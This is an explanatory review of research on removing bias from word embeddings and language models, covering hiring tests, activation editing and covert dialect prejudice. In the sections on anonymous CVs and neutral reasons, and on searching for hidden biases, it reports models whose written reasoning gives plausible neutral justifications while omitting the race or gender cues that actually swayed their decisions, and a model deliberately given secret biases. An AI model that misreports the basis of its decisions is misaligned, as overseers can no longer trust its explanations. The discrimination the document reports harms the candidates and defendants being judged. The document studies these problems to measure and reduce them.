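Adversarial removal, the method that worked well on X-rays in Boston, may remove more gender bias from an embedding than subtraction does. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that it reduced the match between word clusters and the words' original gender associations to 66%, compared with 88.9% for subtraction. Kenna trained the embedding on a single short book, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, so this is weak evidence about embeddings of normal size.

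### Equal averages and LEACE

INLP has no obvious stopping point, and each round can remove useful information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that removal succeeds against every linear classifier exactly when the groups have the same average vector. Such a classifier can then do no better than giving everyone the same score.

A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average vector. The usual measures of training error are convex, so the average error over a group is never lower than the error at its average score. If both groups have the same average vector, the classifier therefore can't do better than giving every word the same score. If the averages differ, a classifier can use the difference to do at least slightly better.

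When an attribute has two values, one projection is enough to make the two groups' averages equal, even if the bias is spread across many features. In the hiring score with a hundred weak features, deleting any one of them barely narrowed the gap between men and women. The difference between the two groups' average vectors combines all hundred features, so removing that direction closes the whole gap. Bolukbasi and colleagues derived their direction from ten word pairs, so it may not match the average difference across thousands of words.

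In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already found that one projection along the difference in averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbours less. LEACE adds a correction for correlations between the features, so the vectors change as little as possible.

INLP and LEACE were both tested on real biographies from the web. A classifier predicts each person's profession, one of 28, from BERT's vector for the text. The gender gap is the typical difference between men and women in the true positive rate, which is the share of people in a profession whom the classifier recognises.

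| | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE test, before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |
| INLP test, before erasure | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |

LEACE cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, most of the gap came back. INLP halved the gap but lost more accuracy than LEACE did.

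### Equal overall, different within each profession

The gap could come back because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, whereas the gap in true positive rates is between women and men in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in their biography test they trained each round of INLP to predict gender within one randomly chosen profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if gender and profession are associated, an edit cannot hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each profession without also destroying the linear information about profession.

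Suppose, for example, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. Suppose also that a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, among both women and men. The overall average is then 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An edit that makes these overall averages equal while keeping nurses one point above surgeons would have to raise men's scores by 0.6 relative to women's in both professions. Male surgeons would then score as more like nurses than female surgeons do.

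He and colleagues tested this on images. In all four models they tried on photographs of celebrities, linear classifiers could still detect the hidden attribute after LEACE among images with the same task label. They also modified LEACE to equalise the averages within each label. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, the change recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The modified version doesn't hide what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis. In the nursing example, it would allow a classifier to pick more women than men as nurses, so a developer again has to choose between equal selection rates and equal treatment of people with the same outcome.

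### What a nonlinear classifier can recover

Two groups can have the same average after linear erasure and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the erased vector is −1 for half of the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way to predict gender gives everyone the same score, but a classifier that squares the number identifies every woman. An employer who accepted everyone above 0.5 would take half of the women and none of the men, so linear erasure doesn't guarantee equal selection rates either.

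Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. Later researchers have come closer to blocking them all than this conjecture suggests, but Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that strong erasure often means removing a large part of the space, which can make the vectors less useful.

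Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that on three datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance after the best earlier method was applied. Their method, Obliviator, measures any statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute, linear or not, and reduces it in small steps. It brought recovery close to chance and made predictions of sentiment in tweets more equal across racial groups. It reduced accuracy more when race and sentiment were more strongly associated in the data, and less with vectors from some newer language models than with BERT's.

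Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further. They train one network to compress each vector and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any dependence that remains. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, with gender recovery at about 56%, close to chance, the results were:

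| | Accuracy in predicting profession |
|---|---|
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 61% |
| Simai and colleagues, without profession labels | 74% |

Their proof that the method can remove gender and keep everything else assumes that gender is independent of the information worth keeping, which is not true of profession. In the example of nurses and surgeons, with equal numbers of women and men, any classifier using vectors that reveal nothing about gender would label the same share of women and men as nurses. At least 30% of people would then get the wrong profession, however good the erasure method. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small departures from independence do little harm, but they warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, a theoretical paper from 2025, calculates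 how much information can survive perfect erasure. The method it proposes needs the full distribution of the vectors, which is hard to estimate from a small dataset.

### Does the leftover bias matter in applications?

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure bias in word vectors, which may be a poor guide to bias in the decisions that harm people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared a standard measure of association between word vectors with gaps in the errors of finished applications, across several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and often there was no correlation or a negative one. The researchers recommended testing applications instead of using the association measure to judge models.

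Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures. The correlation was now moderate to high for programs that interpret pronouns, but there was still little or none for programs that detect hate speech. Even when the vectors showed no association, the pronoun programs' scores for stereotyped and reversed sentences differed by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

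Results for language models are equally mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models on the biographies and found that some measures of internal bias correlated strongly with bias in predicting professions, and others less strongly. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal measure was taken on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

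The objection is a good reason not to read 92.5% as an amount of harm, but it does not justify debiasing by subtraction. If measures on vectors poorly predict how applications behave, a low projection on g is not reassuring either. Most of these studies also compared association scores across models and did not examine the clusters or classifiers that Gonen and Goldberg used.

Testing the same application before and after an edit is more informative. In the pronoun test, subtraction was clearly worth doing because it removed about half of the gap, even though most of the old clusters survive it. In the biographies, what LEACE left behind did matter once the classifier was refitted and could adapt to it. A developer who measured the gap only before refitting would have reported 0.084, about half of the refitted classifier's gap.

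## Telling a language model not to discriminate, and editing its activations

An employer who screens CVs with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can write in the prompt that race and gender must not affect the answer. This seemed to work in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which gave the model Claude 2.0 short invented cases about decisions such as hiring and credit, and varied the person's demographic details. The model favoured disadvantaged groups in some cases and discriminated against them in others. Carefully worded prompts greatly reduced both kinds of discrimination.

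### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They took 111 CVs of people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model had to say whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

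- A short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A warning taken from Tamkin and colleagues, which also forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups and mentions legal consequences.
- A request to check for hidden assumptions and for job requirements that might needlessly exclude a protected group.
- A long statement about fair hiring, which warns that a language model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

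The researchers averaged the results over the four instructions. In the simple version of the test, the race gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in all four open models, which anyone can download and modify. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the race gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from about 2 points to 11.

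The same details produced race gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points on average and 15 points with some individual instructions.

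Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The direction was the same for jobs at General Motors and Palantir. It also didn't change when Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on diversity from Meta's text, so that section doesn't explain the result. They did not establish the cause.

Part of the increase may come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. If a name shifts a candidate's log-odds of acceptance by a small fixed amount, the acceptance rate p changes by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so a 2-point gap would grow to about 4 points. The gap grew to 11 points, so the realistic details must have had some further effect.

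The true uncertainty in the exact sizes could be up to twice what the error bars show, because the calculation treats the four instructions as independent tests even though all four used the same CVs. The instructions failed to keep the gap small, but every prompt contained one, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gap would have been without them.

### Other models and other questions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They made 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one typically Black and the other typically white. The prompt named the firm and the job but did not describe the company's culture or warn against bias.

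The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted white candidates 2.1 points more often than Black ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap in either test.

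These results support the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found. They don't show that GPT-5.4 mini would stay neutral if given a culture description and a top-10% rule, because other models with little or no gap in simple tests showed one under those conditions. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024, and even that model's direction of bias may depend on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier study of real CVs in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction.

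The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, prompting each model to act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version of a CV, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions also differed in wording, with "decisive" on a man's CV where a woman's might have "empathetic". When the researchers made the wording identical, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer who checked only interview rates could see a preference for women and miss that the same model gave them lower salary estimates.

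### Anonymous CVs and neutral reasons

Removing names does not prevent this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Each pair had one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and all four were of broadly similar standing. When the prompt included the details about Meta, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, so the college had served as a proxy for race.

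The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o read them, but neither check found any. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, since it can reason at length before it answers. In one setting, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the name and pronouns flipped its decision on 63 CVs, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

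In one of these pairs, the CV described an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model noted the military background and poor formatting but judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it noted the same weaknesses and concluded that he might not be in the top 10%. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who read only that one. A single flip could be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. The evidence of bias is that most of the flips went in the same direction.

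Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model doesn't need to reason in writing to judge a CV, so it can produce a plausible justification that leaves out what influenced the decision. Written reasoning may be more reliable when the model can solve a problem only step by step. Misleading justifications also occur on subjects that aren't sensitive. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argue plausibly for "yes" both times.

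In hiring tests, researchers have to infer the cause of a decision from many comparisons. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, avoided this by training a model to decide loan applications entirely by an attribute such as nationality or gender. The model still rarely named that attribute in its reasoning.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a vector, called an activation. Their method edits these vectors while the model runs and leaves its parameters alone. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

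1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁ and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that number across activations, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2.
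4. Move every new activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average projection on u is 7 for texts about white people and 5 for texts about Black people, so the midpoint is 6. The method lowers an activation with a projection of 7.5 by 1.5 and raises one with a projection of 4.8 by 1.2, so both end up at 6. Plain subtraction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors, would set both to 0, far from the model's usual values. When Karvonen and Marks tried that, two of their models still worked, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

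The researchers calculated the race and gender directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented cases, not from the CVs. In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. It also removed most of the bias in the college test, although the race direction came from cases that did not involve these colleges. The college result is the best evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to a college's prestige.

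The cost varied between models. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting:

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
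| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing bias can't fully explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Raising white and male candidates to the level of Black and female ones would increase the average by about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the increase would be 12 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general, and an employer might have to adjust its selection rule afterwards.

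An employer can use the method only if it has access to the model's activations. That rules out most commercial models, including the three in which the researchers found gaps of 6 to 9 points.

### Why the edit can work when information survives

The edited activations can still contain information about race. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 2 in each of two numbers, and the second number has twice the standard deviation of the first. Dividing the difference (2, 2) by the standard deviations gives a direction proportional to (2, 1). Moving every activation to the midpoint along that direction removes (2.4, 1.2) from the difference and leaves (−0.4, 0.8). The averages are still unequal, so a linear classifier could still tell the groups apart to some extent.

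Karvonen and Marks tested whether the models' decisions still differed between groups. Group information that survives the edit affects those decisions only if the model uses it. The classifier in the biography test was refitted and could learn to use what was left, but the language models were not trained again after the edit. If an employer later trained an edited model on its own past hiring decisions, the gap could return.

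Simai and colleagues found that editing a model's activations can shift its output towards the other gender while making the original gender easier to recover from those activations. They added a fixed vector to Llama-2-7B's activations to push them towards the other gender. In 93% of cases, the model then gave words for the new gender a higher probability than words for the original one. But newly trained classifiers could recover the original gender from the activations 99% of the time, up from 78% before the change. Their own method changed the preferred words in 99% of cases and reduced recovery to 63%, but it also made profession harder to predict.

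Activation editing also works only for attributes specified in advance. Karvonen and Marks corrected for two races and two genders. They did not report whether the edit changed how the models treated candidates based on age, religion or disability.

### Side effects on other biases

Correcting one bias can affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods: an anti-bias instruction, subtracting a bias direction in one layer, subtracting it in the last five layers, and BiasEdit, which changes a small part of the model's parameters. After each of the 160 experiments, they measured all four kinds of stereotype.

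They used StereoSet, a test in which a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" has three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The stereotype score S is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so the ideal is 50. The coherence score L is the percentage for which it prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one. The overall score combines them:

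overall score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The overall score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. In 31.5% of the checks on the other three kinds of stereotype, the overall score became significantly worse. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, compared with 45% for the instruction, 42.5% for subtraction in five layers, and 35% for subtraction in one layer.

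The overall score also falls when the model becomes less coherent, so the 31.5% doesn't show how often other stereotypes became stronger. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 has an overall score of 72. If a correction lowers S to 52 and L to 75, the score is still 72, although the preference for stereotypes has almost gone. Chand and colleagues did find many cases in which the targeted stereotype score fell and another rose. The scores for religion changed most, but they were based on only 78 items, so a single item could move them by more than a point.

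Researchers have had better results by training against several biases together. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four models to forget stereotypes of all four kinds and learn their opposites. If a stereotype score fell below 50, they swapped the two sets of sentences to avoid reversing the bias. Overall stereotype scores fell from 63–68 to 50–52, and coherence fell by at most 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues targeted every kind of stereotype they measured with StereoSet, so their results don't contradict those of Chand and colleagues. They acknowledge that their method adjusts related biases jointly. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) also reports improvements for several groups at once, with little loss of performance, from a form of worst-group training on BERT and similar models.

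Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better counterexample in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. They trained models only against gender and race bias, and stereotype scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status also improved. Side effects can therefore be helpful, but they can also go too far. In TinyBERT, a small model, the overall stereotype score fell from 58 to 46, meaning it rated the opposite of the stereotype as more likely slightly more often than the stereotype. These benchmarks measure which sentences a model rates as likely, so a good score doesn't show that the model would treat job applicants equally.

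### Searching for biases that nobody named

Developers can correct or monitor only the biases they know about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for others. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests features that might influence the tested model's decisions. For each feature, the system writes two versions of many cases, one that emphasises the feature and one that plays it down or removes it, and compares the resulting decisions. It reports the feature if the difference is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flips.

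They tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's hiring data and on invented loan and university applications. In hiring, the search found that five models favored women and five favored Black candidates without saying so, mostly by 3 to 5 points. These gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had reported, perhaps because every model had to reason before it answered.

The search also found preferences that a test limited to race and gender would miss. One model's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher for candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In the loan test, three models favoured applicants with better English and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to decide whether such preferences are unfair. A lender would find it hard to justify favouring formal writing if the applicants'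 finances were the same.

A model can still be biased even if the search finds nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases largely because it discussed applicants' demographics openly, sometimes as a reason to admit an applicant and sometimes only to call the demographics irrelevant. The researchers also instructed another model to have secret biases, and the search found 34 of 40. The search can't find a bias that the model proposing candidates doesn't suggest, and its strict statistical corrections cause it to miss some small effects. Because it tests each feature separately, it could also miss a bias spread across several features.

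## Training on human ratings: dialect prejudice in language models

The language models in the hiring tests had been trained on human ratings before anyone gave them an instruction. Developers train most commercial models this way, partly to stop them producing offensive text. This human feedback training works well on overt bias, which appears in a model's answers to questions about a group. Covert bias appears only in a model's associations and decisions, for example when it rates two people differently because of how they write.

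### How ratings change a model

The usual procedure, which Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) outline in *Rejected Dialects*, has three steps:

1. A rater, often a crowd worker, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, so that the preferred ones score higher.
3. Developers adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

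Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model on the raters' choices directly.

Training on human ratings easily removes slurs, because raters can see a slur in a single answer and almost all of them will pick the other one. But raters compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't see when a model answers two kinds of speaker differently.

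A short calculation makes this precise. Let r_a and r_b be the rewards for answers a and b to one prompt, and β the strength of the penalty in step 3. If the training fully succeeds, then

new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

An answer with a slur might score so low that the exponent is −10, which cuts its odds by a factor of 22,000, whoever wrote the prompt. Suppose, though, that a model that gives career advice suggests kitchen work over office work to 30% of people who write in one dialect and 20% of equally qualified people who write in another. If raters find both suggestions reasonable, the rewards are equal and nothing changes. If they mildly prefer office work, so that the odds of kitchen work halve for everyone, the rates fall to 17.6% and 11.1%, but the odds are still 1.7 times as high for the first group as for the second. Only a reward that depended on the dialect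 in the right way could close the gap. The formula is only a guide, because real training stops short of this ideal result and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others.

### The same message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. A speaker might write "I be so happy when I wake up" where standard American English has "I am so happy when I wake up". In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to test language models for covert racial bias. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

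They took 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, and also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of adjectives. For the translated pairs, an adjective's association with the dialect is

score = average of log(P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version))

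If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version of a tweet and 1.5% after the standard one, that pair of tweets contributes log(2/1.5), or 0.29. No prompt mentions race. For comparison, the researchers also measured which adjectives the models associated with the words "Black" and "white".

They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of them GPT4 from 2023. These were the five adjectives most strongly associated with each prompt, with GPT3, an older model trained without human feedback, added for comparison:

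| | When the prompt names Black people | When the prompt quotes African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

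Psychologists have asked Americans to pick adjectives for Black people from a list several times since 1933, when the top five were lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid. The models' covert associations scored less favourably than the adjectives people picked in 1933.

The models also associated speakers of African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have less prestige, although the strength of the association explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

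In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was the text of a tweet, presented as the defendant's words. In the first, the model chose between acquittal and conviction for an unspecified crime. In the second, it chose between a life sentence and a death sentence for a murderer.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions, all models | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Convictions, GPT4 | 49.8% | 35.3% |
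| Death sentences, all models | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Death sentences, GPT4 | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The differences between the columns mean more than the rates, because the researchers first corrected for each model's tendency to favour one verdict when given no statement. The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so the test doesn't show how a model would weigh real testimony. Two of the smaller models, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose death more often for speakers of standard English. The content of the tweets also affected the results. The gap in death sentences was 3.0 percentage points when the tweets in the two dialects had the same meaning and 8.5 when they were unrelated. For convictions, the gaps were 8.5 and 2.7 points.

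### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models processed African American English better than smaller models did. They also showed less overt bias but more covert bias, so unfamiliarity with the dialect was not the main cause of the prejudice. However, the top size group contained only GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of feedback.

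Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3.5 with GPT3 to study the effect of training on human feedback. Favourability below runs from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of all the other adjectives.

| | GPT3 | GPT3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |
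| Overt stereotype strength | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.15 | 0.19 |

(The journal article gives the first figure as positive. The negative value comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), and fits the reported significance test.) Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. With only nine prompts per model, the result for covert strength is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-fifths. This is good evidence that feedback widened the gap between overt and covert bias, but weak evidence that it made covert bias worse. GPT3.5 also differed from GPT3 in other parts of its training.

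Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a cleaner experiment, testing the same model before and after training. They applied three feedback methods to Llama 3 8B, an open model, using ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tried DPO on a second model, with other sets of ratings and with three passes through the data instead of one. None of this changed the covert pattern much, while overt associations shifted more easily. DPO raised the dialect scores of Llama 3's adjectives by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly all the scores rose by similar amounts, so the favourable adjectives did not rise relative to the unfavourable ones.

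The pattern differed from the one in the older models. Llama 3 associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. The developer's own version, Llama 3 Instruct, had received far more feedback training, and its associations depended less on how favourable an adjective was. But it associated almost every adjective more with standard English, so Barnhart and colleagues concluded that the extra training had reduced some biases and introduced others. They had the resources to train only a small set of added parameters, which may also have limited how far their own models could change.

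### Word associations in models that pass explicit tests

Besides studying dialect, researchers can look for covert bias with a method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing keys, and slower responses to some pairings suggest an association they might not admit to. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test to check eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

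GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. When a question gave too little information to say which of two people had done something wrong, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. In the association test, the model instead receives a list of words and must write one of two group labels after each. The bias score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

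In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the answer fully matches the stereotype. In another answer, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

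On average, the models showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Some of the strongest results are hard to interpret because "black" is also a colour word with gloomy meanings unrelated to race. The association with unpleasant words was weaker when the researchers used names of African origin.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles to give each, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. The decisions were less biased than the associations, but again 19 of the 21 stereotypes had a significant effect. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Models refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests and never in the association tests, so training to refuse sensitive requests did not make them refuse the word lists.

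Associations also predicted decisions. For GPT-4, a score one point higher multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.4). If the chance of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. Researchers usually found a weaker link for word embeddings, but the design here favoured a strong one. The decision used the same concepts as the word list, and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its decisions may simply have matched what it had just written.

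The model preferred white names when assigning jobs, whereas most recent models in the hiring tests favoured Black candidates. The hiring tests used different models and asked about one candidate at a time, while Bai and colleagues made the model divide two roles between two people. When they asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its answers were less biased. They suggest that human feedback may strengthen bias in comparisons, since raters train the model by choosing between two options, but they did not test this.

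### Is it race or unfamiliar text?

A model might dislike any text that departs from standard English. In the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly other kinds of text evoked the 1933 stereotype:

| Text compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| Standard tweets with random errors added | 0.048 |
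| Stories translated into African American English | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| An invented error, "he am going" | −0.005 |

Random errors had about half the effect of the dialect, although the models found the garbled text much harder to predict. The researchers point out that some random errors, such as a missing "is", happen to match features of African American English. The invented error, which matches no feature of the dialect, had no effect. Single features of the dialect evoked the stereotype on their own, especially "be" for habitual actions, and sentences with more of these features evoked it more strongly. "Finna", meaning "about to", had twice the effect of the Southern variant "fixin to".

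These checks show that errors alone don't explain the bias, but they are less convincing evidence that it is specific to African American English. The difference between African American and Appalachian English was only just significant, and in RoBERTa, Indian English evoked the stereotype almost as strongly as African American English (0.046 and 0.053). The comparisons with other dialects and with random errors covered only GPT2, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2019 or shortly after, and none of the models trained on human feedback.

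Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested for prejudice against dialects whose speakers are not a racial minority. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, they paired sentences in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with standard German. Every model they tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected the same bias. Models can therefore be prejudiced against a dialect without associating it with race. The most likely explanation is that African American English evokes both a general prejudice against non-standard speech and something specific to Black speakers, but nobody has measured the proportions in recent models. The cause makes little difference to a Black applicant, because the dialect works as a proxy for race either way.

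### Newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dialect test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The effect size is the average gap in ratings between the two versions of a tweet, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

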